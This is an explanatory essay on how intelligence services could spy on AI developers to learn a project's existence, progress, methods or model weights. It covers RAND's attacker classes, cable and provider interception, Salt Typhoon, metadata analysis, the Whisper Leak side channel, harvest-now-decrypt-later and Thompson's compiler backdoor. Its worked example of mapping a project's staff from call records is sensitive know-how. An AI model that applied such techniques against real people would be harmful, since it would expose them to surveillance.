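# State espionage and the secrecy of AI projects

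## What an AI project would have to hide, and from whom

In state espionage, a government's intelligence services collect information that its owners want to keep from that government. The classic targets are foreign armed forces, weapons programmes and diplomats. Intelligence services also spy on companies whose technology matters to military or economic power, and developers of advanced artificial intelligence fit that description. Training a leading AI model takes large sums of money, scarce computer chips and years of research, and it produces a file that a thief could copy. A developer may also want to hide from outsiders how far it has got, or that it is doing the work at all.

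Whether an AI project could stay secret depends on what it is trying to hide, which could be its existence, its progress, its methods or its weights. Its progress is how capable its models have become. Its methods, also called algorithmic secrets or algorithmic insights, are the unpublished techniques that make training cheaper or the models better. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Strictly speaking, a secret project is one that hides its existence or its progress. Many well-known companies guard only their methods and weights.

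### Four secrets that come apart

Imagine that a large technology firm has set up a project of about 200 people under a dull name in a leased building. Its data center is an hour's drive away, and the staff tell friends they work on logistics software.

Suppose a local journalist wonders why a logistics team needs as much electricity as a small town, notices that several well-known AI researchers have moved to the area, and publishes the story. The project's existence is now public, but outsiders still don't know whether its models are good or how the team trains them, and nobody has stolen the weights.

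Suppose instead that the firm sends a model under a code name to an outside testing company, which doesn't know who the client is. One of the testers tells a friend in a foreign ministry that he has just watched a model do a month of engineering work in an afternoon. The ministry has learned how far some project has got without learning whose it is or where. The separation is slightly imperfect, because the result also proves that some project exists.

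Methods can leak in a dinner conversation. A researcher might take four sentences to describe a new way of ordering training data to an old colleague, presenting it as an idea she has been playing with. The colleague's employer could then try it and save months of work without knowing that the project exists.

Weights are hard to separate from a project's other secrets. Suppose a technician sells a backup disk containing a model's weights without saying where it came from. The buyer can run and test the model, and so learn something about the project's progress. The buyer may also learn some of its methods. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, noted that a thief might infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. But if the backup is eight months old, the buyer will misjudge where the project stands now, and the file doesn't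 contain instructions for training the next model.

An AI company's methods and its model weights can leak separately. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, discussed its technology. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024), which relays a New York Times report, the intruder did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI. Some knowledge of its methods leaked, but the weights apparently did not. The same year, the weights of a Meta language model leaked onto the internet after the company had already announced the model and described it in a paper.

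The value of each of the four secrets also depends on the thief. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost less than a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Stolen methods don't provide a working model, but they can be used in every later one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Somebody who had obtained this method before publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Methods are only useful to a thief with chips, data and engineers, so a thief with modest means would rather have the weights.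 A rival government that is deciding whether to race may care most about whether the project exists and how far it has progressed.

### How writers on AI came to the question

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard for promising AI projects, and that they would start once prestigious scientists believed that machines far more capable than humans might be near. He argued that tracking the leader would be fairly easy, because agencies could watch the few best-funded projects. Finding every project would be much harder, since AI research "requires only a personal computer". Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes the passage and objects that it treats technology firms as if they weren't already closely tied to the national security establishment.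 Bostrom's distinction between tracking the leader and finding every project still holds, but his remark about the personal computer is out of date, at least for leading models, as RAND's figures for training costs show.

A few years later, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, used a simpler division between technical information, such as code and research papers, and strategic information, such as goals and timelines. Under this division, a project's methods and weights are technical information, while its existence and progress are strategic. Both works are about what a developer *should* disclose, which is a separate question from what it could keep from a determined state.

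In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019; GCR means global catastrophic risk), Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and others to mount increasingly sophisticated attacks on leading AI projects. They feared that a careless or malicious actor might steal a very powerful system and be the first to deploy it, and that theft would make races between developers more hasty. In a footnote, they added that a developer with a comfortable lead will spend more time on safety checks if it trusts that nobody will steal the model in the meantime.

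*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, published in May 2022, was an early full statement of the problem. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at the AI developer Anthropic, wrote it with Lennart Heim of the research group GovAI. They argued that states will spy on AI developers if they *believe* that AI is strategically important, whether or not they are right, and that military uses and economic competition would give states reason to spy even without that belief. Attackers would also have many targets to try. The paper on GPT-3, a language model of 2020, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the work, and the work relied on layers of software and hardware from outside suppliers. Ladish and Heim considered people the weakest part, but they also expected attacks on the suppliers and on AI policy researchers who might know something about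 systems in development. They concluded that protection against states would take an extraordinary effort, and cited the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a case where even enormous stakes had not produced security.

Ladish and Heim's list of recent break-ins includes the hijacking of Twitter accounts in 2020 and the theft of data from the chip designer NVIDIA, both of which they thought were probably or possibly the work of teenagers. Such cases make it hard to believe that an ordinary technology company could hold off an intelligence service. They don't show that any intelligence service had stolen an AI model, and Ladish and Heim did not claim that one had.

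The worry has since become mainstream in the field. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security, so its recommendations call for a little caution.

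### How intelligence services collect

Intelligence services classify their work by where the information comes from. Signals intelligence means intercepting communications and other electronic signals. If the service can read the messages, it gets their content. Otherwise it gets metadata: who contacted whom, when, from where and how much they sent. Signals intelligence overlaps with hacking, and in several countries one agency does both. Interception could reveal methods that the imagined project's researchers discuss by phone, and the pattern of calls alone might reveal that the project exists.

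Human intelligence means getting information from people. An intelligence service may bribe an employee, threaten one, or place its own candidate among the job applicants. These methods can reach all four secrets, because someone has access to each. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most concerned about human sources, and much of their worry was about employees who leak information without noticing, in conference talks or casual conversation.

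Imagery, mostly from satellites and aircraft, shows buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. It can help indicate whether a project exists and, from the size of the site, roughly how much computing it could do, but it does not reveal training methods. Open-source intelligence, which is unrelated to open-source software, draws on what anyone may lawfully read, such as planning applications, job advertisements, company accounts and scientific papers. It can also draw on the fact that a researcher has stopped publishing.

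### Encryption, flaws and suppliers

Encryption makes a message look like noise to anybody without the right key, which is in effect a very long secret number. With sound modern encryption, trying every possible key would take longer than any attacker has, so a spy on the line gets only noise and the metadata. But the message is readable on the phone, laptop or server at either end. Engineers call these devices endpoints, and a spy who controls one doesn't need to break the encryption.

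Attackers often take control of an endpoint by finding a mistake in its software. They have a lot of code to search. Ladish and Heim put the Linux kernel, the core of one widely used operating system, at over 20 million lines. If a programmer forgot to check the length of an incoming message, an attacker may be able to send one that makes the machine run the attacker's instructions. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it issues a repair, called a patch. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to anyone who could repair it, so there is no patch. Pegasus, a spying tool that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, could take over an iPhone without the owner clicking on anything. It cost its government buyers millions of dollars, according to Ladish and Heim.

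Every AI developer also relies on suppliers for chips, cloud services and free software libraries, and accepts updates for many of them. A digital signature on an update proves who sent it, but not that the sender's own computers were clean. A spy who gets into a supplier can thus reach its customers through an update that passes every check. This is called a supply-chain compromise. A careful spy can also make a backdoor, a hidden way in built on purpose, look like an ordinary mistake. Almost nobody can check everything. A commenter under Ladish and Heim's post, who claimed to have worked at two of the largest American technology firms, wrote that both had simply decided to trust the chip makers Intel and AMD.

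### Five sizes of attacker

Whether a defence is good enough depends on who is attacking. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It also defined five matching security levels for defenders, SL1 to SL5.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
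| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Routine operations of capable intelligence services |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

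The classes describe operations, so the same state can run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimates that the most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. An OC5 operation against the imagined project would have five attackers for every member of staff. Those attackers would have legal protection at home, access to communications networks, and equipment and footholds that their service had built up over decades. They could also use bribery, extortion and armed break-in, which are on RAND's list of ways to steal weights.

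A state that has paid $500,000 for a way into a popular web browser can use it on one target after another, and each further use costs far less. An analyst who looks only at the price may therefore wrongly conclude that few attackers would bother. RAND cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a Defense Department allocation of at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. One OC5 operation at the full $1 billion would equal more than a quarter of that allocation, even if the spending ran over several years, which helps explain why even rich states would run few of them.

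RAND's experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, so the descriptions of the lower classes are more reliable.

### The problem of evidence

That disagreement arises because victims don't notice successful spying, and those who do find out have reasons to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum breach in April 2023, but Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that it did not tell the public, who learned of it from the press in July 2024. A count of known cases is therefore only a minimum. The same secrecy affects RAND's own list of attack methods, which includes a method with no public example if several experts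 testified that real cases exist. Part of what RAND attributes to the top class of attackers therefore depends on testimony from people who can't show their evidence.

When most thefts of model weights stay hidden, the absence of a reported theft is only weak evidence that a developer's weights are safe. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that some state has copied a given developer's weights, and that nine in ten such thefts never come to light. Of 100 developers in that position, 50 have suffered a theft, and 45 of those thefts stay hidden. Together with the 50 that suffered none, that leaves 95 developers with no reported theft. The chance that one of these has lost its weights is 45 in 95, or 47%, barely less than the 50% the observer started with. If half of all thefts came to light, the chance would be 33%. These numbers are invented, but in general the absence of reports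 lowers the estimate and never raises it, so it cannot support the claim that foreign services must already have the weights. The starting estimate has to come from other evidence, such as what attackers can do, how good the defences are, and what has happened to comparable targets.

The public record also varies in quality. The strongest evidence is a conviction or a detailed guilty plea, because the defendant had a chance to contest the facts, but it covers only the acts charged. An indictment without a trial is still an accusation. Official attributions, in which one government publicly blames another, deserve somewhat less weight than convictions. The accusing government may have intercepts that outsiders will never see, so its claim is worth taking seriously even though nobody else can check it. It also has political motives for speaking up or staying silent. An attribution is more credible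 if it includes technical detail, or if other governments or an independent security company agree with it.

Press reports from unnamed sources are weaker evidence still, and their reliability varies. The report on OpenAI's breach relied on two people familiar with the incident, who spoke to a newspaper with a reputation to protect. That is enough to say that the breach reportedly happened, but not that a foreign state was behind it. Statements by officials who mention many secret cases without naming any are about as strong. An allegation made without evidence by a commercial rival or a politician shows only that someone made it.

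## Interception of communications

Suppose Ines, who works in the imagined project's leased building, writes to Tomas at the data center, "The new data order worked. We can cut the next run by a third." An outsider who read this message would learn something about the project's methods and progress. Who else could read it depends on the route it takes and who holds the encryption keys along the way.

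The message starts out readable on Ines's phone, which sends it by radio to a mobile mast or a Wi-Fi router. An internet provider then carries it through fibre-optic cables. Network operators choose routes by cost and capacity, so a message between neighbouring towns can pass through another country. Ines's message then reaches the servers of the company that runs the messaging service. The company forwards it over more cables to Tomas's phone, where it is readable again.

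| Where the message is | Ordinary text message (SMS) | Webmail or office chat | End-to-end encrypted app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either phone | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Local network | The phone company can read it | Others see which service Ines uses, when, and how much she sends | Others see which service Ines uses, when, and how much she sends |
| Long-distance cable | Readable, unless the phone companies encrypt the link | Noise and metadata | Noise and metadata |
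| The service's servers | The phone company can read it | The service can read and store it | The service can see who writes to whom and when, but not the text |

Webmail and office chat usually rely on transport encryption, which protects a message between the user's device and the provider's servers, where the provider decrypts it. A spy tapping the cable sees only encrypted data, but anyone who can compel or hack the provider can read the message. An intelligence service therefore has reason to collect from providers as well as from cables.

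### What the 2013 disclosures showed

In June 2013 The Guardian and The Washington Post began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had copied while working as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. The documents showed that the NSA collected communications both from cables and from internet companies. Under the Upstream programme, the companies that run the main American cables had to pick out communications that matched a "selector", such as an email address, and hand them over. Under PRISM, the government sent selectors to companies such as Microsoft, Google, Yahoo, Facebook and Apple, which had to supply the messages in the matching accounts.

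Early press reports took one slide to mean that the NSA could reach directly into the companies' servers. The companies denied it, and in 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American government watchdog, described the narrower procedure with selectors. Even so, the NSA collected more than 250 million internet communications a year, about 91% of them from PRISM, according to a 2011 surveillance court ruling.

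XKEYSCORE was a tool for searching intercepted traffic. A training presentation from 2008 described about 150 collection sites around the world. The volume of traffic was so large that the system kept content for only three to five days and metadata for about 30. According to the presentation, analysts could start without a name by looking for anomalies, such as someone using encryption or someone whose language was out of place in the region. A secret project might attract attention this way if it is the only heavy user of unusual encryption in a small town.

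A later disclosure matters more for model weights. In October 2013 The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were tapping the private links between the data centers of Google and Yahoo. The companies did not encrypt traffic on those links because they regarded them as internal, and Google then hurried to encrypt them. If the imagined project leaves a rented private line between its office and its data center unencrypted, a spy tapping the line could copy everything sent over it, including the weights.

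These documents are more than 13 years old, and tapping a cable now yields less readable content because far more web traffic is encrypted. They are still the most detailed public record of how any large intelligence service intercepts communications.

### The laws that compel providers

PRISM and Upstream both rested on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The act ordinarily requires a court order for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed this requirement for foreigners abroad. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write general procedures, and a special court approves them for up to a year. The agencies then choose the targets themselves and direct American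 providers to help. A foreign AI researcher with an American email account can be a target without being suspected of anything. According to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners this way each year, and the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results.

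Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the law lets existing orders remain in force until they expire. The court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the last day. The House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 in April to extend the power until 2029, but in June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Supporters have since tried to attach an extension to the annual defense bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that this was still unsettled on 18 November. The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for information about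 Americans.

Some lawmakers feared that providers would stop cooperating once the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service points out that the government can still ask the court to force them to cooperate, and that the same court upheld old directives in 2008 after an earlier surveillance law had expired. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially.

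If Congress lets Section 702 expire, the agencies will generally need an individual order for each target, starting in March. Such an order would be hard to get for an engineer at a private foreign AI company, who is not obviously an agent of a foreign power. But the NSA also collects communications outside the United States under Executive Order 12333, which doesn't depend on Section 702. The expiry would therefore mostly protect the engineer's email held in the United States, and would do little to protect messages carried on cables abroad.

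The agencies may also collect and later search messages between an American project's staff and a foreign target. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion piece, refers to press reports of a secret ruling that criticised agencies for filtering data on Americans without logging the searches. The ruling remains unpublished, so outsiders can't check how serious the breaches were.

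China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the security services. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties apply to Chinese companies abroad. The exact scope of the duties matters less inside China, where a provider could not realistically refuse a demand because there is no independent court to hear its case.

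Under a system called SORM, Russian providers must install equipment that gives the security service, the FSB, its own access to communications, so it doesn't need to ask the provider for each target. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights criticised this arrangement because the service could intercept calls without showing the provider any authorisation. Laws passed in 2016 also require providers to store the content of communications for up to six months and to give the FSB what it needs to decrypt them. A Russian provider may not know that an interception is taking place, whereas an American provider knows which accounts the government has demanded and can contest the demand.

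A project can choose which governments have power over its provider, but every provider is subject to at least one. The project could run its own mail server, but the traffic would still leave the building over someone else's cable.

### Salt Typhoon

A foreign intelligence service can't serve a legal order on an American phone company, but it can break into the company's network. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required phone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order could tap a line. A company that complies has a system that lets an authorised operator enter a number and receive copies of its calls. It also has records of the numbers under surveillance. An intruder who takes over the system can read those records and copy calls without a judge's approval.

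In autumn 2024, American newspapers reported that Chinese hackers, whom security companies call Salt Typhoon, had reached such systems. Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) notes that the group is widely attributed to the Chinese government, with links to its Ministry of State Security. China denies involvement. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American civilian cyber defence agency, said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and had compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information connected with court-ordered surveillance, which a Chinese service could use to learn which of its own agents the FBI was watching.

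The public statements don't establish whether the hackers recorded calls through the wiretap systems, or recorded them from elsewhere in the networks and copied only surveillance records from the wiretap systems. In either case, the 1994 law had required every company to build a system that was a valuable target for hackers.

According to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, American officials have named Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen among nine phone companies that the Salt Typhoon hackers targeted. The hackers took audio recordings and many call records. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds Viasat, Charter and Windstream, and puts the total at hundreds of companies. The damage to T-Mobile was fairly limited. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data center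 in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised machine.

American and allied agencies said in an August 2025 advisory that the hackers had done well by exploiting publicly known flaws, and that the agencies had not seen them use a zero-day. The group seems not to have needed its best tools. Companies could have fixed many of those flaws by installing existing patches.

Two disclosures in 2026 suggest that the weakness predates the Salt Typhoon campaign and extends beyond it. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a bipartisan House report from August, which concluded that three Chinese state carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States and connected this presence to the Salt Typhoon intrusions. In November a lawsuit brought to light a report that CISA had commissioned in 2022 and withheld for four years.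 According to Reuters, it warned two years before the campaign became public that attackers could compromise American phone networks from anywhere in the world. None of these accounts establishes that every company has removed the hackers from its networks.

If Ines had sent Tomas an ordinary text message through one of these companies, she would have had to assume that a foreign intelligence service could read it. In December 2024, CISA drew the same conclusion and told senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications.

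### What end-to-end encryption protects

End-to-end encryption keeps the key on the two phones, so the company carrying their messages never has it. The phones need a way to agree on a secret number even if a spy reads everything they send each other. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for this in 1976, and a simplified version fits in a few lines.

Everyone, including the spy, knows the numbers 5 and 23. Ines's phone secretly picks 6, calculates 5⁶, divides by 23 and sends only the remainder, 8. Tomas's phone secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵ divided by 23, 19. Ines's phone then raises Tomas's 19 to the power of 6 and takes the remainder after dividing by 23. Tomas's phone raises her 8 to the power of 15 and does the same. Both get 2, because both calculated the remainder of 5⁹⁰ divided by 23. The spy has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, but neither of the secret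 powers.

With numbers this small, the spy could try every power until one gave 8. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or a related calculation on elliptic curves, and nobody has published a practical way for today's computers to work backwards. The phones then use the shared number as the key for a fast cipher that scrambles the messages.

The method is vulnerable when a conversation is first set up. If the service gives Ines a spy's number in place of Tomas's, she will set up an encrypted conversation with the spy, who can read each message and pass it on to Tomas. Well-designed apps let users rule this out by comparing a short code in person, but few people do.

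Even after that check, the message is readable on both devices, and spyware such as Pegasus can copy it from the screen. If Tomas's phone backs up his chats to a cloud provider without encryption, a government can demand them from the provider, however carefully Ines has set up her own phone.

Still, end-to-end encryption makes it harder to spy on everyone at once. One tap on a cable or one break-in at a phone company can yield the unencrypted messages of everybody in the imagined project. If all 200 people use end-to-end encryption, the spy has to get into phones or laptops one at a time, and every attempt risks discovery. This protects the project's methods less than it might seem to, because one well-chosen phone may hold most of the relevant conversations.

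### What the pattern of contacts reveals

One of the first documents from 2013 showed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Officials answered that nobody was listening to the calls and that the agency had only the metadata. In *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (PNAS, 2016), Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University tested how much such metadata can reveal. They recruited 823 volunteers to install an app on their Android phones. The app recorded the numbers, times and lengths of more than 250,000 calls, and the numbers and times of about 1.2 million text messages, but no content.

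The researchers matched about a third of a large sample of phone numbers to names by automatically looking them up on Yelp, Google Places and Facebook. They also tried to infer private facts from call records. One volunteer had received a long call from a cardiology group, spoken briefly with a medical laboratory and called the hotline for a heart monitor. The researchers inferred a heart rhythm disorder, which other sources confirmed. In another case, they correctly inferred from calls to a gun dealer and a manufacturer's hotline that the caller owned a semi-automatic rifle. They also estimated how many people an analyst could reach by following contacts from a single number. Two steps, to contacts of contacts, would reach about 25,000 people. Three steps, which the NSA's rules had allowed until shortly before, would reach about 20 million.

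The volunteers all used Android and Facebook, so they don't represent the public. The medical and gun cases show that such guesses can succeed, but not how often.

Spies looking for an AI project would instead try to find out who belongs to it. Suppose a project has 40 members, and a spy knows the name of one engineer from her published papers and has a month of call and text records from the local phone company. If any two members have a one-in-two chance of having been in contact that month, the engineer's contacts will include about 20 colleagues, along with perhaps 40 relatives, friends, dentists and plumbers.

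To tell them apart, the spy counts how many of the engineer's other contacts each person has also called. The dentist has called none or one of them. A colleague has called nine or ten, because there is an even chance of contact with each of the other 19. Relatives in a large family might score as high, but they call each other mostly in the evening and at weekends. The spy then looks for members whom the engineer never calls, by searching for numbers that many of the 20 colleagues she does call have in common. The chance that a given member has had no contact with any of the 20 is ½ to the power of 20, or about one in a million, so the spy can get practically the whole staff list from one name.

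Suppose the project's managers divide it so strictly that any two members have only a one-in-ten chance of being in contact. The engineer's contacts then include about four colleagues, who don't stand out because they have mostly not called one another. Even if the spy recognised all four, their contacts would lead him to only about a third of the other 35 members. This division is called compartmentation, and secret projects use it mainly to limit what each person knows. It also hides the staff list, but people work more slowly when they may not talk to each other. These figures are invented, and real contacts cluster by team and friendship, which would help the spy inside each team and hinder him between teams.

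Once the spy has the list, he can study its members' calls to people outside it. Calls to an electricity company and a supplier of cooling equipment would suggest a data center. If six people on the list start calling one another at three in the morning, a long training run may have failed. New numbers appearing in the cluster would show how fast the project is hiring. Call records could therefore reveal that the project exists and give some hints about its progress, but they would reveal almost nothing about its methods and would not contain the model's weights.

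An encrypted app makes the spy's work harder because the phone company's records then show only that a phone exchanged data with the app's servers. To learn who wrote to whom, the spy would need the app company's records or would have to match when one phone sends data with when another receives it. The records that company keeps depend on how the app is designed. When an American grand jury demanded a user's records from the maker of Signal in 2016, the company could supply only the dates when the account was created and last connected.

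### Guessing the topic of an encrypted chat

Metadata can also reveal the subject of a conversation. Chatbots usually send their answers in small pieces as they write them. Transport encryption hides the words in each piece but not the length, because it adds only a fixed amount to the size. Someone monitoring the connection can therefore see the sequence of sizes and the timing between pieces. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, asked whether this information is enough to identify the topic.

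The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and put each to a chatbot 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded only the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies. Then they trained classifiers to tell the money laundering conversations from the rest, and tested them on wordings that were not in the training data. They did this for 28 commercial models. On a measure where 100% means perfect separation, 17 of the 28 scored above 98%. Amazon's Nova models leaked the least, scoring 71% to 78%, and Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84%. Sending several words at a time may have helped protect them.

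A spy watching a whole city would face far more unrelated conversations than McDonald and Bar Or did, so they projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that a spy could find 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations without any false alarms.

That projection is uncertain because a test with at most 11,716 unrelated questions can't distinguish a false alarm rate of zero from one in 10,000. At one in 10,000, the spy would get one false alarm for each real conversation on the topic. If he caught one real conversation in ten, only one in 11 of his alarms would be genuine. Such alarms could still provide useful leads when watching one building, but they would be too unreliable for watching a city.

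McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: adding random padding, sending words in batches and inserting dummy packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. Some providers have introduced countermeasures since the researchers warned them. A spy also has to choose the topic in advance and train the attack on the particular model, so it might show that someone in the leased building is asking about export licences, but it wouldn't reveal an unexpected research idea. The researchers say Weiss and colleagues had earlier gone further, reconstructing plausible sentences from the lengths of individual tokens. An AI project can avoid the problem by running its own model inside the building, so that the traffic never reaches a public cable.

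### Storing traffic for later decryption

A spy who can't read a message today can keep it. In the toy example, he would store the scrambled message along with the 8 and the 19 that the phones exchanged. If he later finds a way to recover the secret 6 from the 8, he can calculate the key and read everything encrypted with it. A sufficiently large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster, could do this with real key exchanges. Nobody is known to have built one. The ciphers that scramble the messages themselves are in less danger, as McDonald and Bar Or note, but that doesn't help if the spy can recover their keys.

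Storing encrypted communications until they can be decrypted is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) notes a warning from the American standards institute NIST that adversaries may benefit from this practice. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing it, but does not name a case. Rules from 2009, which The Guardian published in June 2013, allowed the NSA itself to keep encrypted communications for as long as they might be useful to its codebreakers.

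A service could easily store the traffic of one target. If each of the 200 people in the imagined project sends 50 megabytes on a working day, they produce about 2.5 terabytes a year, which fits on a single hard disk. Storing a whole country's traffic is much harder, so a service has to decide early which projects' traffic to keep, and a project that nobody has noticed is less likely to be chosen than a famous one.

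Stored messages are worth reading only if their secrets still matter when the encryption is broken. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must hold, *y* the years it will take to change to safer encryption, and *z* the years until somebody can break the old kind. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some secrets will come out too early. An informant's name may have to stay secret for 30 years, so a government has reason to worry even if *z* is 20. Messages about AI training methods lose their value sooner because the field moves quickly. A project whose methods stay valuable for two years, and which can change its encryption in one, is at risk only if *z* is less than three.

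Post-quantum cryptography bases the key exchange on mathematical problems that researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. Signal began using it in 2023 and Apple's iMessage in 2024. It protects only messages sent after the change, so those a spy has already stored remain exposed.

### The warning of December 2026

The estimate of *z* became less certain on 2 December 2026, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of "some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, the three bodies judged that the advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, but they called for speeding up the move to new encryption that an executive order had set in motion in June.

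On the same day, the NSA issued its own, more strongly worded advisory, which called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency told operators of national security systems to isolate and monitor any systems they could not repair immediately. The advisory is compatible with the joint statement, which leaves open the possibility of an attack that is significant but not immediate, or immediate but not widespread.

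Neither the officials nor the companies have said which encryption systems the discoveries concern. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, mentions that experts already thought 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used form of key exchange, was vulnerable to quantum computers. It is a plausible candidate, but the report doesn't identify it as the system involved.

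The announcement was easy to confuse with one from two days earlier, when Anthropic published findings by its AI models on a theoretical attack on "structured lattice" problems, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum encryption. According to Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*, the company said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. An American official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. The public knows almost nothing about the weakness that prompted the government to recommend replacing the older encryption.

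Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government in a joint statement and urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had received a briefing and that it was "a big deal" (WPXI, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*). Cloudflare sells security services, so his alarm is not entirely disinterested. The outside experts cited in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) were calmer and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to change soon. These experts can judge only what is public, and the people who have seen the discovery can't describe it.

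The June order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. An AI project can move faster because it controls most of its own software. Its models may also find a practical way to break a common form of encryption, which would be a new kind of secret to protect. A foreign service that stole the method could use it to decrypt years of stored traffic from other targets, and would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

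## Hidden access through software and hardware

End-to-end encryption protects Ines's messages only if her phone does what its makers claim. Ines can't check this, and neither can the project's security staff, who did not write the phone's software or design its chips. The same is true of the servers on which Tomas trains the models.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his Turing Award lecture that checking software is harder than it looks. The lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), describes a backdoor that leaves no trace in the program anyone would inspect.

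Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which computers run. Thompson altered a compiler so that it recognised the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler translated that program, it added an instruction to accept a password that Thompson knew, as well as the user's own. Someone who read the login program's source code would find nothing wrong.

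The trick was still visible in the compiler's own source code, so Thompson added another. A compiler is a program too, and programmers use the old version to translate the new one. Thompson's compiler recognised when it was translating its own source code and put both tricks into the new compiler. He could then delete them from the source. Every later compiler would contain the backdoor and pass it on, although its source code was clean.

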